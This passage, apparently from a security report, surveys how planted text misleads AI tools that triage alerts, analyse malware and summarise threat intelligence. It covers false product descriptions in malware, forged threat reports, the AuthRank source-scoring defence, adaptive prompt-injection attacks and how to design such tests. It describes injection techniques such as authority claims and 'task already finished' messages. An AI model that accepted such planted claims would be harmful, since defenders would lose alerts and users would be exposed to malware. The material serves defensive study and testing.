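| Linux | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Linux | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |

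The account usually either changed Gemini's verdict to benign or had no effect. Gemini rated 30 Windows files benign, one suspicious and four malicious, and its confidence in those four did not change. GPT and Claude rated no files benign. The size of the average downgrade implies that GPT rated 22 of its 25 downgraded files suspicious and gave no judgement on the other three, while Claude rated all 15 of its downgraded files suspicious.

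GPT and Claude also reported slightly lower confidence in their verdicts on files they still classified as malicious. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's confidence fell by 0.074 for ten such files and Claude's by 0.019 for 20. Chance would not easily explain either drop, but a model's stated confidence may not reflect how uncertain it is.

The soft rates for GPT and Claude are less certain than they appear in the table. Choi and colleagues compared those models' verdicts on the altered files with Gemini's verdicts on the originals, so a file that GPT would have called suspicious even without the change still counts as a successful attack on GPT. GPT rated nine files suspicious both before and after the change, and any of them among the 35 would inflate its soft rate. The strict rate of zero is unaffected, because neither model called any altered file benign.

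Which rate matters more depends on the workflow. In a product that closes benign items and leaves everything else open, a strict success hides the file from analysts, while a soft success only moves it down their queue. In a product that blocks malicious files and lets suspicious ones run, a soft success may be enough to let the file run. Attacks can also rank differently on the two rates. Choi and colleagues tried three versions of the account on Gemini. One had a strict rate of 40.0% and a soft rate of 68.6%, while another had a strict rate of 51.4% and a soft rate of 60.0%.

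The lower success on Linux files suggests that the misleading account has to match what the program does. Many of the Windows samples captured the screen or monitored other programs, as security products also do. The Linux samples looked more like malware that recruits small internet-connected devices, which a security product has little reason to do. Attackers therefore have an advantage when their malware resembles legitimate software.

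The experiment used only 35 files, so its results have a wide margin of uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available when Skynet appeared, more than a year before *ALIBI*. The researchers did not run the altered files to confirm that they still worked. They argue that the programs must work because no executable part changed, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than Skylight Cyber's test on live machines. The analyser received a summary of each file, not its code, so the rates may not apply to a system such as Microsoft's Project Ire, which examines a program's functions one at a time.

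Models that read code can be misled too, at least in simple cases. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) tested agents that read programs through Ghidra, a decompiler, by planting text in small, harmless programs. One program printed a greeting, but an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-8B reported that it printed the first ten Fibonacci numbers. Another program created a file if it didn't already exist, but the agent reported that the program added two numbers.

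The same two programs misled an agent built on a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The agent used an extra tool that found the greeting, but left it out of its conclusion. Crawford and colleagues note that a human analyst would easily recognise the planted text as suspicious. They tested only a few programs and no real malware, so their result shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

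### Why ignoring commands is not enough

A false description of a program, like a forged approval note in a log, contains no instruction for the model to refuse. Weighing such statements is part of the model's job. The text in a malicious file can reveal the address it contacts or the data it steals, so a model that ignored all text would lose valuable evidence. Gemini weighed the evidence, as its developers had asked, but gave too much weight to claims that anyone could have written.

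Suppose a file's code alone indicates a 90% chance that it is malicious, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a certain kind of product description used to be 20 times as common in benign files as in malicious ones. The description then lowers the odds to 9 to 20, a 31% chance that the file is malicious. But once attackers add such descriptions as often as real companies do, the description is equally common in both groups, and the chance should stay at 90%. A model trained on ordinary software may keep applying the old ratio of 20.

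Claude sometimes even treated the account as evidence against the file. When it kept the malicious verdict, it pointed out that legitimate products rarely contain text that defends them to people who take them apart. It also compared the functions each program could call with those it would expect from the claimed product.

Choi and colleagues tried to get Gemini to reason in a similar way by adding instructions saying that text and names in a file are under the attacker's control and that a program's claims about itself need verification. In a new run on the same 35 files, the strict success rate was 82.9% without these instructions and 42.9% with them. The soft rate fell from 88.6% to 62.9%. The instructions were not tailored to the attack, since they did not mention the particular kind of account it used. The researchers did not test an adaptive attack, although a real attacker could revise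 the account in response to the instructions.

The instructions therefore prevented about half of the benign verdicts, but Gemini still judged 15 malicious files benign. The test contained no benign files, so it did not measure whether the instructions cause more false alarms. A more suspicious model might flag real security software more often, because that software also captures screens and monitors other programs. The instructions also call for verification, but the analyser gave Gemini no verified facts about who had made the file. Gemini could only compare the account with other details in the same file and with what it had learned in training.

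### Evidence from outside the account

Checking a digital signature is the most direct way to test a claim about who made a program. A company signs its software with a secret key, and anyone can verify that the holder of that key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. An attacker can type the company's name into a file but cannot produce the company's signature without the key. Choi and colleagues propose that ordinary software should check the signature, compare the file with known products of the claimed company, and label each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted for the model. They did not build or test this.

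A missing signature proves little, since many legitimate programs have none. Some signatures also do not identify a developer, such as the "ad hoc" signature on Gaslight. The analyser therefore needs to report who signed a file, not just whether it is signed.

Provenance checks examine how a file was produced and published. The six poisoned Python packages would have failed a simple one, because their version numbers had no matching releases or changes in the projects' public source code. Other provenance records are less reliable against this worm. According to Raj, it can take over a project's automated build system, obtain a genuine certificate in the project's name, and use it to sign a false record of how the package was made. A check that only confirms that a signed record exists would then pass the malicious package, because the signature does come from the project's build system,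 which the attacker controls.

Detection signatures are patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. A matching program finds them no matter how convincing the text around them is. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checked files first against such patterns, then with a statistical classifier, and finally by running them in an emulator, which imitates a computer. In the system's standard version, the patterns stopped about 75% of attacks with altered files. This fell to about 25% when the attackers tried to avoid content that triggered the patterns. Patterns are also weak against new malware. Apple's detection rule for Gaslight matched only the exact file, so a copy with a single changed byte would have escaped it.

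Running a file in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, shows what the program does regardless of any claims written in it. However, malware can behave differently in a sandbox. Skynet checked for signs of several common virtual machines before continuing. Gaslight receives its settings from its operator, so a copy run without them might do very little. Ponte and colleagues also point out that a sandbox stops each run after a limited time, and that it may take several runs to reveal everything a program can do.

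Someone also has to interpret the recorded behaviour. In the experiment by Ponte and colleagues, the emulator stage rarely caught altered malware that had got past the earlier stages, even though the alterations did not affect what the programs did, because the model that judged the recordings was less accurate than the one that judged the files. A sandbox would help even less against the false accounts in *ALIBI*. It might show that a program captures the screen, but the false account already includes this and attributes it to a security product. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the claimed company made the program, so a provenance check is still necessary.

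These checks don't help if the system stops before reaching them. Ponte and colleagues tested faster versions of their detector that accepted a file as soon as the statistical classifier was confident it was benign. The fastest to train caught about 96% of ordinary malware, but attackers could defeat the whole system by fooling the classifier alone. A product that closed a case whenever a language model judged a file benign would have the same weakness. The standard version had no such shortcut and was the most robust overall, but it took at least four seconds per file on average because most harmless programs went through all three stages.

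## Forged and poisoned threat-intelligence sources

A forged report about attackers can mislead every organisation whose software collects it, whereas a forged log entry or a disguised file usually misleads an AI product about a single alert or program. The forger may only need to post the report on a forum or blog. Researchers call this data poisoning, which means planting false material in the data that an AI system learns from or consults.

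### From a forum post to a blocked address

A threat-intelligence system starts by gathering raw material. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023) lists public feeds, commercial suppliers, an organisation's own logs, hacker forums, social media and news articles among the usual sources. Software then extracts and stores the useful parts, such as the names of groups, their techniques and indicators of compromise. When an analyst or another program asks a question, the system retrieves a few relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer may be a report for someone to read or a list of addresses for a firewall to block.

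Many systems retrieve passages by similarity. The software turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This doesn't check whether a passage is true, so an attacker who can guess the question can write a false passage that matches it closely. The attacker has a further advantage when the threat is new, because the collection contains few honest passages about it.

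*Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) distinguishes several kinds of false statement an attacker might plant. An invented software flaw wastes defenders' time. A wrong description of a real flaw leads them to defend against the wrong attack. A third kind, which the paper calls negative intelligence, denies that a real threat exists.

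A false statement looks like any other stored fact once the software has extracted it. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) gave a fake passage about the hack of SolarWinds, a network software company, to a system that builds a database of linked facts. The system recorded "clicks an icon" as a technique used in the hack. A later search for attacks that used this technique returned SolarWinds.

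The damage is most direct when the output controls other software. If a forged report lists a payroll company's domain as an attacker's server, an automatic block can cut staff off from the payroll service. In *From Sandbox to Enforcement*, Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype in which a single match in an outside source makes an indicator eligible for automatic blocking. They acknowledge that a poisoned entry could make a harmless address eligible too, but they have not yet connected the prototype to a blocking tool.

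A forged report can also say that an attacker's domain is harmless, and a triage agent that consults the report may then close an alert about that domain. This mistake is harder to notice than a blocked payroll service, because staff will soon complain about the blocked service but nobody will complain about the closed alert.

### Poisoned malware collections

Someone has already poisoned VirusTotal, the file-scanning service, though perhaps not deliberately. According to the public vulnerability database AVID (2023), researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples in a short time, all with the same compilation time and with code that was 74 to 98% similar. The researchers found that a tool had generated them as variants of one original file. Some variants could not run, but security products still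 classified them as that ransomware. Ranade and colleagues add that intrusion detection systems that take data from VirusTotal also classified them that way.

AVID does not identify the culprit or the motive. The researchers noticed the samples because there were so many, so a smaller batch might have gone unnoticed.

A small batch of poisoned apps can be enough to mislead a malware detector. In experiments for *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) took harmless Android apps and added a file that antivirus engines already recognised. An average of 20 engines then flagged each app. Developers of malware detectors often use such verdicts to label their training data. When these apps made up 1% of the training data, the detectors' performance fell by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. Making a detector flag one particular harmless app took poisoning only 0.015% of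 the data, or six apps in 40,000.

### Can professionals recognise a fake report?

Ranade and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise fake intelligence. They trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports about attackers. They gave it the opening sentences of real texts and used it to generate the rest. One of the resulting texts described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian and based in Moscow.

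Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 real and 28 generated texts. They could not use search engines or other outside sources.

| | Judged true | Judged fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 | 74 | 280 |
| Generated texts | 220 | 60 | 280 |

The professionals accepted 79% of the generated texts and 74% of the real ones, a difference small enough to be chance. They were correct in 266 of their 560 judgements, or 47.5%, while guessing would average 50%. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, but that figure counts only the real texts judged true. The participants tended to believe what they read, and their experience did not help them tell real texts from generated ones. The fakes they caught tended to contain more language errors, which newer models rarely make.

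The experiment measured whether the fakes looked plausible, not whether checking would expose them. An analyst could have found in a minute of searching online that APT41 is not Russian. But a claim about a domain that nobody has written about is much harder to look up.

A later study had a similar result with a different task. In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) asked 10 analysts and 11 students which of 100 texts a small language model had written. They had chosen the model's most realistic output for the test. Average accuracy was 49.95%. Among larger language models given the same texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% and GPT-4o scored 52%. A purpose-built detector caught all 50 generated texts but also flagged 16 of the 50 human-written ones.

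Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not solve the problem of forged threat intelligence, because knowing whether a language model wrote a report doesn't show whether the report is true. Google's and Microsoft's products now use language models to write genuine intelligence, and criminals can write false reports without them.

### Scoring the source instead of the text

If the wording reveals so little, a system can consider where a statement came from. Khurana and colleagues tried this in 2018 with posts from Reddit. Graduate students labelled a sample of posts as credible or not, and the researchers kept the 1,206 on which the students agreed well enough. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from each post's wording, age and length, the reputation of any linked website, and the author's record on Reddit.

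The model correctly classified 71.5% of a balanced set of posts, misjudging more than a quarter of the credible posts and more than a quarter of the non-credible ones. It also favoured older posts and established accounts. This is a drawback for threat intelligence because, as Khurana and colleagues note, news of software flaws tends to appear on informal sources before it reaches the official databases.

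In *AuthRank*, first posted in October 2025, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues apply the idea to systems built on language models. They assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection and write them so that the system will retrieve them for a particular question. They also assume that the attacker does not know about the scoring and so does not try to defeat it. The attack succeeds if enough forged passages reach the language model to determine its answer.

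The score borrows from PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. It works in five steps:

1. A language model compares pairs of documents on similar subjects and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one builds on the earlier one. This rating becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one. (The researchers also describe using real citations or individual claims, but report results only for these inferred links.)
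2. Each document receives a score from the documents that link to it. A link from a high-scoring document is worth more.
3. Beyond a chosen age, the score falls by 1% of its value for each further month, so that old reports do not crowd out new ones.
4. The system adds the average score of the author's earlier documents, which helps a new report from an established author.
5. It rescales the totals so that the lowest score in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1.

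The formula for the second step is

score(d) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ share(j→d) × score(j)

where n is the number of documents, β is 0.85, and the sum covers every document j that links to d. The share is the weight of j's link to d divided by the total weight of all of j's links, so a document that links to many others passes less to each.

To answer a question, the system first retrieves the passages most similar to it, twice as many as it needs. It then keeps the half with the highest AuthRank scores and tells the language model to prefer high-scoring sources. Selecting by similarity first prevents a famous but irrelevant document from displacing a relevant one.

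### What AuthRank achieved

The largest test used MS MARCO, a public collection of general questions and answers, with one to five forged documents added for each question. Jia and colleagues compared AuthRank with the same system without a defence, and with the same system after removing all forged passages. AuthRank improved accuracy over the undefended system by about 10 to 15% in most cases. MS MARCO doesn't record authors or dates, so this test covered only the scores from links. They did not compare AuthRank with any other defence.

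For threat intelligence, the researchers built a collection of about 300 excerpts from security companies, news outlets and Wikipedia. They asked five questions about known groups and added ten forged passages for each.

| Question | Correct answer | Forged answer | Highest honest source (score) | Highest forged score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's affiliation | Russia | China | Wikipedia (0.92) | 0.31 | Correct |
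| Fancy Bear's nature | State-sponsored | Independent firm | CrowdStrike blog (0.87) | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus Group's targets | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | Wikipedia (0.85) | 0.33 | Correct |
| Scattered Spider's purpose | Cybercrime | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| Meaning of "Scattered Spider" | A criminal group | A desert spider | Cyware blog (0.94) | 0.25 | Correct |

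The model never gave the forged answer. But Jia and colleagues do not report what it answered without the scores, and it may already have learned in training that Cozy Bear is Russian. The table therefore shows that honest sources scored higher than forged ones, but not how much the scores changed the answers.

Another test did include the undefended system. The researchers wrote a blog post in the name of a fictional security executive, saying that a domain was harmless and that defenders should suppress alerts about it. In the scenario, an attacker has registered the domain for a future campaign. Without AuthRank, the model relied on the post and labeled the domain benign. With AuthRank, the post scored only 0.05, and the model replied that it did not know because it lacked reliable sources.

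"Unknown" is the right answer here, but it protects an organisation only if an alert with an unknown domain stays open. An honest warning about the domain from an unknown researcher would also have scored low for the same reason, and the model might have discounted it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that first reports matter most in threat intelligence, and that they did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine ones.

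The assumption that attackers ignore the scoring also favours the defence. Suppose four later posts repeat a forged post, each links only to it, and nothing links to them. Each copy then has the formula's minimum score, (1 − 0.85)/n, and the forged post has 1 + 4 × 0.85 = 4.4 times that minimum. The copies need not cite the post openly, because a model infers the links from the content. The researchers mention such "authority farming" as a problem for future work.

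In the domain test, the top-ranked honest document scored 0.21, lower than the best forged passage for each of the five questions about groups. Ten forged posts about the new domain might therefore have outranked every honest document. The model might still have refused to answer, as it did when asked about Scattered Spider's purpose, where the best score was 0.22.

### When reputable sources are wrong

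Practitioners rely on reputation too. All four security practitioners surveyed for *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) considered it important to act first on reports from organisations on a trusted list. This is sensible when time is short, because a company with a long record of careful work is more likely to be right than an anonymous account.

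Reputation scoring also gives attackers a reason to take over a trusted account. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones share index fell 145 points in two minutes, according to Khurana and colleagues. A reputation score based on the account's history would have rated the false message highly. Wikipedia, the top source for two of AuthRank's five questions, lets almost anyone edit most of its pages.

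Attackers can also build a reputation themselves. Ranade and colleagues cite a campaign that Google discovered in January 2021, in which government-backed attackers targeted security researchers using fake accounts and blog posts about software flaws. A reputable source can also make an honest mistake.

### When sources agree

Requiring agreement between sources would stop many forgeries, but it would also discard much true information. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites a study by Bouwman and colleagues that found little or no overlap between the indicators two leading commercial suppliers provided for 22 groups of attackers. A customer who acted only on indicators that both suppliers reported would have ignored almost everything either reported about those groups.

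Sources can also agree merely because of how a system collects its data. Kekatos and colleagues ran 35 malware samples in a sandbox and looked up the resulting file hashes, addresses and domains in two public databases. Of these 168 items, 48 had a match and so became eligible for blocking. But 34 of the matches were file hashes found in the same database the researchers had downloaded the samples from. They count only the other 14, all network indicators, as independent evidence. Even some of those may not be independent, because the same organisation runs both databases, and one contributor could have reported a sample to one and its addresses to the other.

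Research on faked images faces the same problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that two detectors with the same training data and underlying model do not provide independent evidence. Likewise, the 20 antivirus engines that flagged the harmless Android apps agreed because each had recognised the same planted file.

Suppose an attacker posts on a forum that a payroll company's domain is controlling infected computers. Within a week, five reports say the same:

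| Report | Where it got the claim | New observation? |
|---|---|---|
| A security blog | The forum post | No |
| A news article | The blog | No |
| A public feed of malicious domains | The blog | No |
| A second feed | The first feed | No |
| An AI-written weekly briefing | The news article and both feeds | No |

Paul Kantor, who wrote a theoretical appendix to *Confidence Assertions*, describes a way to combine independent reports by converting each report's probability of being right into odds and multiplying the odds. A report that is 80% likely to be right has odds of 4 to 1. Two such reports give odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability of being right. Five give 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

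But the five reports about the payroll company are not independent. If the forum post is false, all of them are false, so together they count as one report, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A system that blocks domains above 95% would block the payroll service if it counted five reports, but not if it counted one.

Even 80% is too high for an anonymous post, because it assumes the claim is as likely to be true as false before the first report arrives. If only one in ten such claims is true, the starting odds are 1 to 9. One report then raises the probability to 31%, while five independent reports would raise it to 99%. Mistakenly counting reports as independent causes a larger error when the starting odds are lower.

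A copy adds evidence if its author checked the claim and would have dropped it if it were false. For example, a blogger who had examined an infected computer and seen it contact the domain would be a second source. Finding the post convincing is not enough, because fake reports often convinced the professionals in the GPT-2 experiment.

Kantor calls this repetition an echo chamber and recommends preventing it with better records instead of more complicated mathematics. Every report should have a label showing whether it describes a new event or adds to an earlier report. But reports rarely list everything that influenced them, and a forger can label a copy as new. A threat-intelligence system can still follow the links and dates it has, group reports that lead back to the same origin, and treat any report of unknown origin as a possible copy.

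The organisation can also look for evidence that the forum post could not have influenced, such as its own records of which computers contacted the domain and which program on each made the connection. Kekatos and colleagues likewise consider agreement between different sensors more robust than a single match in a public feed.

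## How to design an adversarial test

An adversarial test measures how often manipulated material changes a product's output. The experiments with logs, files and forged reports all did this, but some left out a comparison that a buyer would need. For example, Pandey and Bhujang did not do a clean run of their malicious log entries, and the test of the warning instructions for Gemini included no harmless files.

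A test of an agent that triages reported emails could have six steps:

1. Name the harmful outcome, such as "the agent closes the alert about a phishing email".
2. List every field that an attacker can write and the agent will read.
3. Fix what the attacker knows about the agent and how many tries they get.
4. Run each email twice, once clean and once manipulated, and include harmless emails.
5. Count the correct verdicts that the manipulation changed, and the harmless emails that the agent flagged.
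6. Repeat the test after each update to the product.

### Setting the rules

Designing a test starts with choosing the harmful outcome, because that determines what counts as a successful attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, classifies problems by their impact. Most published tests of prompt injection check for an unwanted action, such as sending a user's data to a stranger. A triage agent can do more harm by closing an alert without acting on it, so a SOC has to write its own check for whether an attack succeeded.

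Testers can easily leave fields off the list. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google tool that starts by mapping which sources an agent can read and which tools it uses to read them. It treats each pairing of source and tool as a separate route, since a tool that summarises a mailbox may handle planted text differently from one that searches it. The routes into an email agent include linked pages, text in images, and any threat-intelligence entry about the sender's domain.

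Testers also have to exclude attacks that no real attacker could carry out. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, could edit only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Ordinary programs and language models checked its attacks and rejected any that broke the rules. Email tests need a rule that the manipulated email must still be malicious, because if a tester removes the phishing link, the agent may be right to call the email benign.

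*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sets out three levels of attacker knowledge: complete access to the model's internals, access to the probabilities behind each answer, and access to the answers only. It argues that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. One defence attacked in the paper, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design and 95% of the time with it.

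An attacker who obtains a copy of the product can practise on it for as long as they like without alerting anyone. This is a reason to allow the attacker more than one try in the test, even though an outsider usually can't see whether a SOC closed an alert.

### Clean and manipulated runs

Suppose testers run 100 malicious emails clean, add misleading text to each one, and run them all again.

| | Manipulated: judged malicious | Manipulated: judged benign | Total |
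|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: judged malicious | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Clean: judged benign | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The manipulation changed 24 of the agent's 80 correct verdicts, a success rate of 30%. Without the clean run, the testers would count 38 successful attacks, because they would include 14 emails that the agent had already missed in the clean run.

Six verdicts changed in the other direction. The added text may have made the agent suspicious, or its answers may vary from run to run. A second clean run would measure that variation. If 3 of the 80 correct verdicts changed without any manipulation, then about 3 of the 24 successes may be noise. But noise is very unlikely to explain all 24. If the text had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and at least 24 of the 30 changes would be harmful only about once in 1,400 tests.

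The harmless emails catch a product that flags everything, which would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a milder form of this problem in *PIPETTE*. They trained a small Llama model to keep behaving correctly when the material it was given contained attacks. After the training, the most effective of three new attacks succeeded on only 6 of 40 tasks, but the model completed only 15 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. The equivalent in alert triage is a rise in false positives.

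Adding the misleading text to some of the harmless emails is also useful. If the agent flags those, it is reacting to the text and not to an attack. This could cause false alarms in practice, because many legitimate emails carry a footer saying a scanner found them safe.

Whenever possible, a program should decide whether an attack succeeded by checking what happened, for example whether the alert is now closed. Summaries have to be read to be graded, and many researchers use a language model for this. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool the grading model too, and they checked every success by hand. A human grader should not know which summaries came from manipulated items.

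### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses text written in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. He, Wang and colleagues point out that researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know the defence and plan around it and for attackers who keep querying the product and revise the text after each failure. A thorough test includes both kinds of adaptive attack.

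Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

Two of the defences work through the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with an adaptive search. Of four separate programs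 that scan text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

In each round of the adaptive search, a language model proposed attacks, a program scored the results, and the model revised the most promising attacks. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Hundreds of people had more chances than one program, but the result shows that an automated search can miss attacks that people find.

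These experiments show that the defences can be broken, but not how many resources an attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker large resources. The results still make it hard to trust low success rates measured with fixed attacks. In the log study, Pandey and Bhujang used input separation similar to spotlighting, but forged claims of authority still changed 15% of labels. An attacker who revised the claims might change many more.

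Newer models are harder to attack. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) ran four adaptive attack programs against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues stress, however, that no such experiment can prove a defence robust. A test can show only that determined attempts to break the defence failed.

### Many successes, one trick

An attack success rate measures how often attacks work, but not how many different kinds work. Damianakis and Psounis designed their program, AutoPI, to measure both. It uses a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes, such as imitating the structure of trusted text or claiming authority. A language model writes one attack of each kind for the situation being tested. When an attack fails, the same model acts as a judge to explain why, then writes another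 version of the same kind.

"Coverage" here means the share of techniques with at least one success. The table compares two rival programs, Climbing the Hill and PIMiner, with two ways of running AutoPI. All were tested on the same benchmark against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B. The success rates come from runs with equal computing budgets, but the technique counts also include longer runs of the rival programs.

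| Attack program | Prepared beforehand | Scenarios with a successful attack | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, revising one known attack | No | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, trying the whole catalogue | No | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The program that succeeded most often was one of the least varied. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. A developer who tested only with that program could fix one weakness, see the success rate drop sharply, and conclude that the product was safe.

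AutoPI leads in coverage partly because its search is guided by the same catalogue used to measure its results. Damianakis and Psounis checked this by comparing equal numbers of successful attacks, and AutoPI still covered 22.9 techniques on average to PIMiner's 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the catalogue, PIMiner did as well or better over all scenarios. The paper's claim that AutoPI succeeded 20 to 50% more often against Claude Haiku 5.5 is based on very few successes. AutoPI succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, and two of its rivals succeeded in 5.

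Other evidence suggests that a general search can overlook the best technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating the turns of a conversation, that figure fell to 36%.

Repetition also matters when developers train a model on the attacks they have found. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported in November that agents retrained on a bigger set of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The finding comes from *PIPETTE*, in which He, Wang and colleagues ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks and trained small models on the successful attacks. They then tried three new attacks on 40 different tasks. The table shows how many tasks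 the most effective new attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by trial and reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, by imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, by trial and reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, by imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks on Qwen and RL-Hammer found 4,282, but PISmith's set gave worse protection in the first row. Only that row shows a large gap, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The other gaps are one or two tasks. For Llama, the two sets were also nearly the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 attacks.

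"Easier to hijack" here means easier than after training on the smaller set. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen model, so both sets made the model harder to hijack than it was before training. Damianakis and Psounis cite a more direct example of harm, in which researchers added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

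He, Wang and colleagues suspect that both programs kept reusing a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. To check, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then scored how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks. The scores stopped improving early, although the programs kept finding successful attacks. Both programs have incentives for variety, but these are based on differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its incentive by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

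Their own system rewards the attack program for finding new strategies. On the three models they tested this way, adaptive attacks then hijacked between 0 and 10% of the 40 tasks. The system also trains the defending model differently, so the variety of attacks may not fully explain these results. Either way, a vendor that reports thousands of attacks should also report how many techniques they represent.

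### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier automated attackers that tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026, by self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that succeeded, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. In early experiments with only one defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of strategies. Using many defenders with different weaknesses led to more varied attacks.

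OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the finished attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a public contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. Part of the gap came from practice against the target. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try attacks on the target first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

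OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, whose results show how much a success rate depends on the choice of test:

- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in a chat message.
- In the replica of the contest, where the attacks arrive through tools, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.
- On attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6's success at resisting ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

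The last group includes the strongest attacks that GPT-Red found, and grading errors can prevent any model from reaching 100%. Even so, the 0.05% figure is the least relevant to a SOC, because its attackers will not use chat messages or limit themselves to the attacks OpenAI trained against. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

OpenAI also checked that GPT-5.6 had not become safer merely by refusing more requests, and reports no loss of ordinary abilities. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, so a SOC would need a public program such as AutoPI, or human testers.

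### Why a simulated analyst is not enough

Simulating a model is cheaper than attacking a real one thousands of times. Pandey and Bhujang's log study used a simulated analyst, a program that imitated a language model's verdicts using success rates from earlier research. For direct commands without defences, it predicted a 92% success rate for labels, but the rate with the real model was 0%.

The error extended beyond direct commands. The simulation's predictions for labels were wrong by 30 percentage points on average, although the real success rate averaged only about 13%. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommended responses, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The simulation was almost right on one important result, predicting that imitated structure would corrupt 95% of summaries without defences,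 when the real figure was 96%. But nobody could have known which predictions to trust without running the real model.

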